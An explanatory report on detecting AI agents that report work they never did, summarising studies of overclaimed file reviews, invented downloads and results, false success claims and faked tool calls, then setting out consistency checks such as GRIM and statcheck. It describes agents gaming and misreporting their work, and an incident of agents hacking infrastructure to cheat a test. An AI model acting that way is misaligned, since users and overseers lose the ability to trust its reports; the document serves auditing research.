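# Detecting AI agents that report work they never performed

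## What it means for an agent to report work it never did

AI agents are language models that carry out tasks in steps, using tools such as a command line, a web browser or a database. When an agent finishes, it reports what it did, and the person who set the task usually relies on that report to decide whether to accept the work. The report can be false. Suppose a company asks an agent to review forty code files for security problems. The agent opens twenty-five of them but reports that it reviewed all forty. A reader can't tell from the report that the agent skipped fifteen files, any of which may contain a serious flaw.

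In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents sets of files to review and recorded every step. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of 221 files but wrote that it had read all 221, "not a sample". Its review missed a defect that the researchers had placed in one of the 46 unopened files. In another run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 mathematical proofs but wrote that it had read all 240 in full.

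### The report and the records behind it

In the forty-file review, the agent makes a tool call each time it requests a file. The software around the model, called a harness, fetches the contents and passes them back. The transcript records the agent's messages, tool calls and tool outputs in order. Here it would contain the contents of only twenty-five of the forty files. An artifact is a file that the work leaves behind, such as a log, a data table or a piece of code. The end state is the condition of the files, database or website after the agent stops. The report is the agent's final account of what it did and found, including any document it delivers.

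Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses a flight booking to distinguish an agent's report from the end state. The agent may finish by writing "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. In the forty-file case, the end state doesn't help, because the files are unchanged whether or not the agent opened them. Only the transcript can show whether it did. The record an auditor needs therefore depends on the task.

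The person who reads the report seldom sees any of these records. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the run as a black box to the user, who has only the final report to judge by. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in organisations that use agents for research, where the people who act on the numbers often never see the code, the logs or the intermediate files. Part of the reason is the effort it takes to read them. The 221 files in the example above run to about 11,500 lines, and anyone who read the full transcript of a thorough review would be doing much of the reading they had hoped to delegate.

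### Kinds of false report

An overclaim is a report of work that the agent's own transcript shows it did not do. The agent in the forty-file case overclaims, which an auditor can establish by comparing its report with its tool calls. Overclaiming does not depend on the quality of the review. An agent that opened twenty-five files and happened to find every flaw would still overclaim if it reported reviewing forty.

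A report contains an undisclosed omission when it says nothing explicitly false but doesn't mention a gap in the work. In one of the runs that Smyth and colleagues recorded, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but compiling a file doesn't show the model its contents, and the agent had never opened 85 of them. To find an omission, an auditor has to check the transcript for the gap and the report for any sentence that admits it. A report on incomplete work is misleading if it overclaims or leaves the gap undisclosed, but incomplete work alone doesn't make a report false. In another run, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read 74 of 240 proofs line by line and described 113 unread proofs as "the main gap" in its account.

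A false success is a claim of completion that the end state contradicts. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer it has updated a reservation and refunded $686, when the database has no record of either. An auditor can check the claim against the database without relying on the transcript. The claim can also be a status value. In AppWorld, a set of test tasks built around simulated personal apps, some agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" into a database field, and Advani counts a false success when an agent writes "success" but automatic tests of the app data fail. An agent can report a false success without inventing any steps. For example, it may have sent the refund request but overlooked the error message that came back.

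Fabrication means reporting an action that never happened or a result that nothing produced. Guo and colleagues asked agents to download a document and then analyse it, but gave them no download tool. Some agents invented the contents, saved them in a local file, and reported a successful download. An auditor who only checked that the file existed would miss this, so the auditor has to look for an action that could have produced its contents. The researchers treated an agent as honest if it disclosed that the material was a simulation, even by a hint inside the file.

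Misattribution is harder to see because the number is real, but the agent reports it as the result of an experiment, metric or run that it did not come from. Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined scientific papers that agents had written, along with the agents' files. One paper gives 0.1000 as the result for an encoder, a component that turns raw sensor readings into a form a model can use. A simple search would find that number, since it matches 24 entries in the agent's files. But the entry whose context fits best is a configuration setting, and human annotators judged that the number did not belong to the reported result. By contrast, a claim of 0.8749 for an entropy, a measure of disorder, matched an output-file entry of 0.87487 labeled as the same quantity. To catch misattribution, an auditor needs the record of the particular experiment, because finding the number somewhere in the files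 is not enough.

The categories overlap. An agent that invents a document and reports having downloaded it has fabricated the contents and also overclaimed the download.

None of these definitions requires an intention to deceive. Each compares a report with a record, and an auditor can make that comparison without any theory of what went on inside the model. This holds even for Guo and colleagues, who use the word "deception". They write Φ for a judgment of whether the task succeeded (1 for yes, 0 for no), g for the user's goal, R for the final report and τ for the run itself. Deception in their sense occurs when

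Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g),

that is, when the task looks complete from the report and incomplete from the run. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, adopt nearly the same formula and drop the word, calling the phenomenon a mismatch and declining to treat it as evidence of intentional deception. The law on human researchers draws a similar line. Under the federal rule that ORI (2025), the US Office of Research Integrity, applies to government-funded health research, fabrication means "making up data or results and recording or reporting them". Intention, knowledge or recklessness comes in only at a later step, when an institution decides whether the act amounts to misconduct.

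### Why look to research-fraud forensics

Research-fraud forensics examines published science for signs that the reported work did not happen, or did not happen as described. One part of it, called forensic metascience in Heathers's *An Introduction to Forensic Metascience* (2025), uses statistics, software and close reading to test whether a paper's details are consistent with each other. For example, a test can check whether the stated number of participants could have produced the stated average. Heathers presents the aim as adjusting how much a reader should trust a paper, not as finding fraud. Digital Science's *FoSci* proposes the broader name "forensic scientometrics" for work that also covers images, data and networks of publications.

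Forensic methods for checking scientific papers are a natural starting point for auditing agents, because both fields have to judge work that the reader did not watch. A journal's readers were not in the laboratory, just as the company in the forty-file case was not watching the tool calls. But an auditor of agents can have more evidence. An outside reader of a scientific paper usually has the paper and little else, and many forensic techniques are designed to work within that limit. With an agent, whoever runs the harness can keep the transcript and every file. Alfaqeeh and colleagues make this point about tests of research agents, where the outputs that conventional publishing leaves out are available for inspection. Some of the borrowed methods may therefore use less evidence than an auditor could have.

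### How to measure a check

A check can miss a false report or flag a true one. Sensitivity is the share of false reports that the check flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of true reports that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged reports that are false, which is what matters to someone deciding whether to act on a flag. Machine-learning papers usually call sensitivity "recall", and some report F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision.

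Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all reports that are false before anyone applies a check. With sensitivity s, false-alarm rate f and base rate b,

precision = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b)).

We can apply a hypothetical check that flags 80% of false reports and 10% of true ones at base rates from actual studies. Smyth and colleagues found misleading reports in 622 of 1,140 file reviews, on tasks they had designed to be demanding. In simulated customer service, Advani labelled 616 of 9,876 runs as false successes, but only 15 of the 4,050 runs that dealt with telecom problems.

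| Source of the base rate | False reports per 10,000 | Correctly flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File reviews (Smyth and colleagues) | 5,456 | 4,365 | 454 | 91% |
| Customer service, all tasks (Advani) | 624 | 499 | 938 | 35% |
| Customer service, telecom only (Advani) | 37 | 30 | 996 | 3% |

The check is the same in every row. An auditor could act on nearly every flag in the file reviews, but in the telecom tasks about 97 of every 100 flags would be on agents that had reported truthfully.

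Many detectors give each report a score, and the auditor chooses the cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more false reports but also raises more false alarms. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a detector across all cut-offs. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen false report gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen true one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. No language model that Advani asked to judge the customer-service runs had an AUROC above 0.65. AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so a detector with a high AUROC can still have poor precision where false reports are rare.

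The meaning of a tool's precision also depends on what the tool is built to flag. The checker that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built certifies numbers as supported, so its precision is the share of certified numbers that are in fact supported. Most of the numbers it could not certify did have a proper source, so an auditor who treated "not certified" as "false" would have made more wrong accusations than right ones.

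### What an auditor might rely on

There are five main answers to the question of what an auditor should rely on:

- Test whether the reported numbers can all be true together, which requires little beyond the report itself.
- Look for statistical signatures, patterns that are common in invented data and rare in real data.
- Trace each claim through its provenance, the recorded chain from the claim back to the action that produced it, and accept only what leads to a record.
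- Go to the work itself, by inspecting the end state, repeating some of the work independently, or planting known errors to see whether a reviewer finds them.
- Give the report or the transcript to an LLM judge, a large language model whose task is to decide whether it shows completed work.

The answers differ on whether a check would catch a capable fabricator, meaning an agent that knows the likely checks and shapes its report and artifacts to pass them. Such an agent could test its own figures for consistency before submitting them, but it would have a harder time controlling the results someone else gets by rerunning the experiment. The answers also differ on what a failed check shows. A number with no matching record may be invented or a mistake, but as Alfaqeeh and colleagues point out, it may also be a value that the agent computed and never saved.

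## How often agents report work they did not do

In April 2025, the AI research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have taken actions it could not have taken. For example, it said it had run code, though it had no tool for doing so. Several research groups have since tried to measure how common such claims are. Their figures for a single model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, range from 1.5% to 95%.

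### File reviews that agents could have finished

The most detailed count comes from OverclaimBench, the source of the earlier examples of the 221 code files and the 240 proofs. Smyth and colleagues wrote its five tasks: a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of cloud-infrastructure settings (100 files), a release check on a payments service (221 files), a check of mathematical proofs (240 files) and a plan for a software team's next round of work (519 documents). Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs.

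Nothing prevented the agents from finishing. The tools worked, and every set of files fit in the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of all eight proprietary models. The largest set, the proofs, filled 76% of the smallest of those windows. The instructions were neutral and asked the agent to say how it had scoped its review.

To measure what an agent had read, the researchers first listed the lines in each file that appeared in no other file. A program counted a file as touched if any of those lines appeared in tool output that the model could see. A search that returned one unique line was enough, but listing the file's name was not. Reading by subagents, helper agents that do part of the main agent's work, also counted. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the agent's final message and saved report with the list of untouched files, and sorted each incomplete run into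 one of three groups: overclaims, undisclosed omissions, and admissions.

Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%). In 622 of those runs (80.4%), the report was misleading.

| Model | Runs | Incomplete | Overclaimed | Left the gap undisclosed | Admitted the gap | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 61 | 36 | 0 | 25 | 59% |
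| GLM-5.3 | 100 | 60 | 31 | 8 | 21 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100 | 60 | 35 | 5 | 20 | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 53 | 39 | 1 | 13 | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 100 | 82 | 8 | 54 | 20 | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100 | 57 | 42 | 5 | 10 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 75 | 48 | 14 | 13 | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 40 | 22 | 12 | 6 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100 | 67 | 42 | 15 | 10 | 85% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 100 | 82 | 28 | 46 | 8 | 90% |
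| GPT-5.6-sol | 100 | 59 | 34 | 22 | 3 | 95% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 100 | 78 | 44 | 31 | 3 | 96% |

Models with similar totals could mislead in different ways. Grok-4.6 seldom made a false statement about coverage but often didn't mention the files it had skipped, whereas every misleading report from Claude Opus 5 contained an explicit false claim. An auditor who looked only for false statements would therefore miss most of Grok's misleading reports. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no more candid about incomplete reviews than less capable ones. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it.

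These figures probably understate the problem, because a file counted as read if even one of its lines reached the model. In one run, GPT-5.6-sol wrote that it had read all 240 proofs. The run counted as complete because the model had received some text from every proof, but it had received only 57% of the lines. Across the study, agents read every unique line in 19.3% of runs.

Using a language model for the sorting adds a little uncertainty. Smyth and colleagues had the model judge each incomplete run eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the runs. Most of the disagreements were over whether a report overclaimed or merely left the gap undisclosed, and both count as misleading. A model can be consistently wrong, but the task here was narrow, since the model only had to compare each report with a list of the untouched files.

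The false reports mattered to the quality of the reviews. Each set of files contained one to four planted defects, and the researchers had recorded which lines a reader had to see to find each one. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when those lines had appeared in their tool output, and 1.8% when they had not.

| Type of run | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, gap left undisclosed | 42.0% |
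| Incomplete, overclaimed | 58.2% |
| Incomplete, gap admitted | 76.8% |

Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, partly because many of the admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hardest to spot. But their users knew that part of the material was unchecked. Overclaiming reports left out more than half of the planted defects and gave users no such warning. Overclaiming and missed defects usually both result from files that the agent never read, so overclaiming doesn't itself cause the misses.

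Smyth and colleagues also tested whether splitting up the reading would help. They gave three Claude models and three GPT models the same five tasks, with an added instruction that either required the agent to hand substantial parts of the work to subagents or forbade it. Each version had 600 runs. Requiring subagents raised the average share of files touched from 86.9% to 97.3% and the share of planted defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. Incomplete runs fell from 342 to 195, but the share of them that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

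The researchers conclude that subagents improve coverage but not honesty. Misleading reports fell from 276 to 183 because so many more reviews were complete. A company that required delegation would therefore receive fewer misleading reports, but when a review was incomplete, the agent would be less likely to say so.

These rates may not apply to agents in general. Five tasks are a small sample, and smaller sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. The researchers refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, and acknowledge that this may have biased the results against that model or its developer. Each proprietary model also ran in its own developer's command-line program, so differences between models may come partly from that software. Agents may also behave differently if they suspect a test. If they overclaim more when they believe nobody is watching, the true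 rates would be higher.

### Tasks that agents could not finish

In the file reviews, an agent could always avoid a false report by doing the rest of the work. Guo and colleagues tested 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on 200 tasks where this was impossible. The tasks covered fields such as medicine, law and economics, and each contained an obstacle that stopped the agent from doing what the user had asked. An honest agent had to report the obstacle or say where its answer had really come from.

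| Obstacle | What the agent did | Average rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool is broken | Answered without reporting the failure | 62.5% | 27.5% to 97.5% |
| The file lacks the information needed | Answered without reporting the gap | 76.4% | 55% to 90% |
| The file won't open, but one with a similar name will | Used the other file without saying so | 53.6% | 2.5% to 90% |
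| There is no download tool | Did not report the failed download | 72.0% | 30% to 97.5% |
| There is no download tool | Invented the file and saved it | 22.3% | 5% to 42.5% |
| The file to download does not exist | Did not report the failure | About 60% | 0% to 82.5% |
| The file to download does not exist | Invented the file and saved it | About 45% | 0% to 70% |

Some of the acts in these rows are more serious than others. An agent that reads a similar file without telling the user has still read something, and its answer may be right. It is more serious for an agent to write a medical record itself and save it under the requested name, because the user then has a document with no source. Across the two download tasks, agents more often failed to mention the failure than invented a file.

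The wording of the request affected the rates considerably. Many of the tasks told the agent to answer in a fixed format, such as a single multiple-choice option, which leaves little room to mention a problem. When the researchers removed that requirement for three of the models with high rates, the share of answers that hid the obstacle fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek-v3.1-terminus, from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi-k2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. An explicit instruction not to guess and to report anything unusual lowered the rates for these three models from 64–83% to 25–50%. Because the agents still hid the obstacle in at least a quarter of answers, they need some other check besides the instruction.

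OpenAI's GPT-5 stood out in the download tasks because it never hid the failure when the file did not exist. It often wrote a substitute file, but it labelled the contents as synthetic, which Guo and colleagues counted as honest. However, it answered without reporting the failure in 62.5% of the tasks with a broken reading tool. GPT-5 also judged all the answers in the study, including its own. The judgments were simple, such as whether an answer mentioned that a file would not open, which leaves less room for favouritism than a general rating of honesty would.

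### Coding sessions with real developers

Researchers designed both those sets of tasks, so neither can show how often false reports come up in ordinary work. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions, from September 2024 to April 2026, in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The developers had made the logs public.

The researchers looked for episodes of misalignment, meaning breakdowns that became visible because the developer corrected the agent or objected. A language model, GPT-5.4, picked out 29,896 candidates and then discarded those that the conversation did not support, which left 16,118. Two experts read a sample of 200 and judged 93% to be genuine. The model then sorted the episodes by type and labelled 22.58% as cases in which the agent had misreported the state of its own work. Typically, the agent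 reported that a test, an upload or a deployment had succeeded, and the developer's next message showed that it hadn't.

The 22.58% figure for agents misreporting their work is a share of the 16,118 episodes, not of sessions. It represents about 3,640 cases, which would affect 17.7% of the 20,574 sessions if each occurred in a different session. One session can contain several episodes, so the share of sessions with such a complaint may be well below that. The figure also isn't a rate per report, because nobody counted the reports that were true.

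The count also leaves out every false report that the developer did not challenge. Tang and colleagues counted only cases with a correction or objection in the chat, so they missed those where the developer silently fixed the problem or believed the agent. Developers tend to discover quickly that a claim about passing tests is false, because the program fails when they run it, but they may never discover that an agent did not read every file it claimed to, because nothing breaks. The 17.7% is therefore an upper limit on the share of sessions with a recorded complaint, and the share with a false report could be higher.

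Inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, but the number of episodes per developer message fell over the same period, so the growing share doesn't show that false reports became more frequent. The increase in share was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers analyzed agents built into code editors and agents run from a command line separately.

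### Research papers written by agents

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) contains 201 research tasks from machine-learning workshops. It reports that coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in 80% of cases.

That figure comes from ten tasks, which the researchers hand-picked as suitable for experiments, and from one agent, Anthropic's Claude Code running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In eight of the ten, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data. With so few cases, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 49% to 94%. The model is also several generations old. The study is more useful for showing how the false results arose. When its code failed to run, the agent generated simulated numbers and wrote them up instead of reporting the failure, even when its instructions told it not to fabricate results.

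Chen and colleagues also compared how well human experts and language model judges caught invented results. The ten experts, who had reviewed for major conferences, mainly read the papers and caught some inventions because the numbers were implausible. One noticed a score of 0.65 for random sampling, which should have been close to 0.5. The language model judges could also inspect the code and logs, and they found more cases than the experts did.

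*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger and more recent test. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. Nine agents each attempted all 15, producing 135 submissions, each with a paper, its code and its logs. The agents had no time limit, and after each session the researchers could restart an agent up to five times so that it could check and improve its work. The instructions included rules of conduct, one of which was that every number in the paper must trace to a log entry.

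An automated judge built on GPT-6-Astra then audited each submission for integrity, using a list of specific questions drawn up with the scientists. The judge had to justify each answer in writing and point to evidence, according to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, who looked for misattributed numbers in the same 135 submissions. The judge audited each submission four times. A submission passed a question only if at least three of the four answers were favourable, and it had to pass every question to pass the audit.

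Only 21 of the 135 submissions passed. GPT-6-Astra wrote 11 of them, GPT-5.6-sol six and Claude Opus 5.5 four. The other six agents had no passes. The strict rule explains only part of the low pass rate. If a submission had needed to pass only 90% of the questions, 31 would have passed, still with none from those six agents.

Of the other 114 papers, the judge found false claims of completed work in 68, about half of all submissions. These are the closest match to the reports discussed here. The judge also found a mismatch between the paper and its code in 90 submissions and numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence in 85. Many submissions had more than one of these faults.

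Newer models falsely claimed to have completed work in far fewer papers than older models from the same developer. Claude Opus 5 made such claims in 11 of its 15 papers, compared with two of 15 for Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol made them in four of 15, compared with one of 15 for GPT-6-Astra. Fifteen papers per model is a small sample, but the difference between the two Claude models is too large to attribute to chance alone.

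An agent could also mislead itself. Lee and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch script left out all four tests at one setting. The agent then wrote a program to check that the work was complete, but the program took its list of tests from the same faulty script. It reported that 41 of 41 runs had finished, although the agent had never started the four omitted tests. Checking only for missing output would not have revealed the gap, so an auditor would have had to go back to the original plan to find it.

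The judge's verdicts call for some caution because GPT-6-Astra graded a test in which it also had the best results. In a trial on 52 submissions, the GPT-6-Astra judge reached the same verdict on integrity in all four rounds for 86.5% of them, compared with 69.2% for a judge built on Claude Opus 5.5, but consistent verdicts can still be wrong. The researchers also compared the judge with the scientists, and it agreed with all 41 of their criticisms about whether a paper had achieved its research goal. However, they never asked the scientists directly whether the reported experiments had taken place.

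### What developers have found

Developers now look for this behaviour in their own models and report it in system cards, the documents in which they describe a model's tests and risks. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's 2026 system cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims". Anthropic also warns in the card for Claude Opus 5 that the model can pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours that appeared when people used the model for coding.

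OpenAI has also tried to train the behaviour away. Its GPT-5 system card of August 2025 describes giving the model impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure, in response to o3's false claims. That may explain why GPT-5 did so well when Guo and colleagues asked for files that did not exist. But the three GPT-5.6 models, released after this training began, were misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete file reviews, possibly because a model can learn to admit that a task is impossible without learning to admit that it stopped early.

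A more serious case occurred in 2026, when OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation hacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, according to Smyth and colleagues. The agents expected someone to inspect those transcripts. This was one unusual incident, so the figure can't be used as a general rate, but it shows that agents sometimes falsify the records an auditor would use to check their reports.

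### Why the rates differ so much

How often agents report false work depends partly on the circumstances in which they work. For *DECEPEVAL*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,532 tasks in two versions that shared the same facts, files and tools. One version was neutral, and the other added a few sentences meant to induce deception, such as a warning that the agent might be replaced if it missed a deadline, or a hint that nobody would check its work closely. In long tasks with many steps, the added sentences raised the share of runs that a judge model classed as deceptive from 3.1% to 99.6% for Grok 4.5 and from 1.5% to 47.8% for GPT-5.6-sol. These figures include some behaviour other than false reporting, such as exploiting flaws in software tests.

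Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol both appear in three of the studies, so we can see how much each model's results change with the measure used.

| Measure | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6-sol |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading reports, share of incomplete file reviews (Smyth and colleagues) | 59% | 95% |
| Misleading reports, share of all file reviews (Smyth and colleagues) | 36% | 56% |
| Explicit overclaims, share of all file reviews (Smyth and colleagues) | 36% | 34% |
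| Research papers with false claims of completed work (Lee and colleagues) | 11 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Deception in long tasks, neutral version (Xu and colleagues, *DECEPEVAL*) | 58% | 1.5% |
| Deception in long tasks, with an inducement (Xu and colleagues, *DECEPEVAL*) | 83% | 48% |

Even which model looks more honest varies across the three studies, so no single study can establish which one gives the more reliable reports. In the file reviews, Opus 5 looks more honest if undisclosed gaps count, but the two are about equal if only explicit false claims do. In the other two studies, GPT-5.6-sol looks much more honest.

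Whether the agent could have done the work also affects the rate. When a tool is broken, every run gives the agent a failure to disclose. When the task is feasible, an agent that finishes has nothing to hide, so the overall rate depends on two separate quantities:

share of misleading reports = share of incomplete runs × share of incomplete runs with a misleading report.

In the file reviews, the overall rate is 67.9% × 80.4%, or about 55% of all runs. An agent can lower this rate by finishing more of its work, even if it is no more candid when it falls short. A simple instruction may be enough to achieve this. Claude Opus 5 left 61 of 100 file reviews incomplete in the main experiment, where it never used subagents, but only 28 of 100 when instructed to do all of the work itself.

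Longer reports are also more likely to contain a false claim. Suppose that each of an agent's claims independently has a 1% chance of being false. A short message with five claims would contain a false one about 5% of the time, but a paper with 100 claims would do so about 63% of the time. An agent will therefore fail much more often on a test that fails a whole paper for one false claim than on a test of short messages, even if it is equally careful in both. This is one reason to expect a higher rate in research papers than in the simulated customer service that Advani studied, where about 6% of all runs ended in a false success.

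The studies differ in who judged whether a report was false and what that judge could see. In OverclaimBench, a program established which files the agents had touched, so the central fact doesn't depend on opinion. Tang and colleagues relied on developers to notice the problem, which must leave out many cases. Chen and colleagues used two language models as judges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude had also run the experiments, and it gave that work significantly higher scores than Gemini did. Claude may simply score more generously in general, but the study can't rule out that it favoured its own work.

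An auditor who needs a base rate should start from the study whose tasks most resemble the work being audited. A rate of around one half is a reasonable starting point for an agent that has to read hundreds of files without supervision, but it would be far too high for short tasks that leave a clear result in a database.

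## The case for testing whether a report's numbers can be true together

Numbers that come from one experiment limit each other. If an agent tests a program on 40 questions, the program must get a whole number of them right, so only 41 accuracy scores are possible, from 0% to 100% in steps of 2.5 points. An agent that makes up a score has no count to work from, and it may easily choose one that isn't among the 41. A consistency check looks for results that the experiment could not have produced.

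The best reason to start with these checks is that an auditor can apply them without the transcript, the agent's files or a second run. A short program can test every number in thousands of reports. The result also doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. An auditor who knows how many questions there were and how the agent rounded can determine whether a score is possible, however convincing the rest of the report is. *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026) argues for fixed procedures wherever one is enough, because a model that checks its own writing has the same blind spots it had when writing.

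### Averages that whole numbers cannot produce

The best-known check of this kind is GRIM, short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means", which Brown and Heathers (2016) introduced in *The GRIM test*. It applies to averages of whole numbers, such as answers on a scale from 1 to 7. Suppose a paper gives an average of 5.19 for 28 people. The test has four steps:

1. Multiply the average by the number of people: 5.19 × 28 = 145.32.
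2. Round to the nearest whole number, because the answers must add up to one: 145.
3. Divide by the number of people again: 145 ÷ 28 = 5.1786.
4. Round to the original number of decimals and compare: 5.18, not 5.19.

The next possible total, 146, gives 5.21. No set of 28 answers averages 5.19, so either the average or the number of people is wrong.

An average reported to two decimals can have 100 different endings, but 28 people can produce only 28 of them. An average made up at random would therefore pass about 28% of the time. This chance rises with the number of people, and from 100 people upwards every average passes. Several wrong averages are easier to catch than one. In Brown and Heathers' example of six mistyped averages for 75 people, each has a 75% chance of passing, but there is only a 17.8% chance that all six pass.

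Averaging over several questions makes the test weaker. If 21 people each answer three questions and the paper gives one overall average, that average comes from 63 answers, so the auditor has to use 63 in place of 21.

Brown and Heathers tried GRIM on 260 articles from three leading psychology journals. They could test the averages in only 71, mostly because the others had no suitable data or too many participants. Of the 71, 36 contained at least one impossible average and 16 had substantial problems. They asked for the data behind 21 articles and got data or enough detail to check nine. All nine contained reporting errors. In one of the nine, though, some averages that had looked impossible were correct, because Brown and Heathers had mistaken a combined score for a single answer.

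### Standard deviations and p-values

GRIMMER extends GRIM to the standard deviation, which measures how widely values spread around their average. *The GRIMMER test* (Anaya, 2016) showed that when data are whole numbers, only certain standard deviations and variances (the standard deviation squared) are possible. The test first applies GRIM to the average, then checks whether a set of whole numbers of the reported size could have the stated standard deviation, and finally checks whether the average and standard deviation can occur together.

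Anaya gives the example of five whole numbers with an average of 1.0 and a variance of 0.2. Five whole numbers can have an average of 1.0 or a variance that rounds to 0.2, but not both. To average 1.0, the numbers must add up to 5. The variance equals the average of the squares minus the square of the average, so the squares must add up to 5 × (0.2 + 1.0) = 6. But a whole number and its square are either both odd or both even, so if the numbers add up to 5, the total of their squares must also be odd and can't be 6. Rounding can't explain the result, because 6 is the only total of squares that gives a variance between 0.15 and 0.25.

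Statcheck, a program for testing p-values, checks a different relationship, the one between a p-value and the numbers that determine it. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect, and researchers commonly call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Papers usually print these numbers together, as in "t(86) = 2.31, p = .02". Statcheck finds such passages, recalculates the p-value and compares it with the printed one. If the paper had printed 1.31 instead of 2.31, the recalculated p-value would be about 0.19, and the result would no longer be significant.

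Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues ran statcheck on more than 250,000 p-values from eight major journals for *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (2015). Half of the papers that used significance tests had at least one p-value that didn't match the statistics reported with it, and one in eight had a mismatch that may have changed the conclusion. *Research practices and statistical reporting quality in 250 economic psychology master's theses* reports that, in the same research, 9.7% of individual p-values were inconsistent and 1.4% were inconsistent enough to change the conclusion.

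This is an impressive record of finding errors that reviewers and editors missed, but it comes from ordinary published research, most of which nobody suspects of fraud. If half of all papers fail, a single failure can't be strong evidence that someone invented the result.

### Applying GRIM to an agent's accuracy score

Agents often report accuracy, which is an average of whole numbers because each answer counts as 1 or 0. Suppose an agent reports 83.7% accuracy on 40 test items. Getting 33 right would give 82.5%, and getting 34 right would give 85.0%. No score in between is possible, so the reported figure can't be the result of one run on all 40 items.

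A percentage with one decimal place can take about 1,000 values, and a test with N items can produce about N of them. If an agent picks a percentage at random, the chance that the test could have produced it is about N/1,000. Checking for this is therefore a strong test of a report at 40 items, weak at 400 and useless from 1,000 upwards.

Repeated runs weaken the test in the same way as extra items. If the agent runs the 40 items five times and reports the average accuracy, that average is the total number of correct answers divided by 200. A score of 83.7% is still impossible, because 167 correct answers give 83.5% and 168 give 84.0%, but a random percentage is five times as likely to pass as it would be with a single run.

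| Items × runs | Answers behind the score | Chance that one invented score passes | Chance that five invented scores all pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 × 1 | 40 | 4% | Under 0.001% |
| 40 × 5 | 200 | 20% | 0.03% |
| 400 × 1, or 40 × 10 | 400 | 40% | 1% |
| 1,000 × 1, or 40 × 25 | 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

The last column shows why an auditor should test a whole table of results together. At 400 items, one invented score passes 40% of the time, but five separately invented scores would almost certainly include an impossible one. More decimals also help, since reporting 83.72% instead of 83.7% raises the limit from 1,000 answers to 10,000.

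These chances assume that an agent is equally likely to invent any percentage, which probably makes the check look better than it is. An agent that prefers round numbers might write 85.0% or 90.0%, and both are possible with 40 items.

### Scores that have to fit together

Scores that are possible individually may be impossible together. Suppose that 20 of the 40 items are faulty pieces of code, and the agent reports that its detector had 85.0% recall and 90.0% precision. Recall of 85.0% means the detector found 17 of the 20 faults. Precision is the share of its alarms that were correct. With one false alarm, precision would be 17 out of 18, or 94.4%, and with two it would be 17 out of 19, or 89.5%. The detector therefore can't have had 90.0% precision if it had 85.0% recall.

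*Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) turns this reasoning into a general test. Sorting items into two classes produces four counts, the correct and incorrect answers for each class. If the auditor knows the size of each class, two of the counts determine the other two. A program can then try every possible combination of counts and check whether any gives all the reported scores after rounding. *mlscorecheck* (2023) describes free software that does this, given the scores, the precision of the rounding and a description of the experiment.

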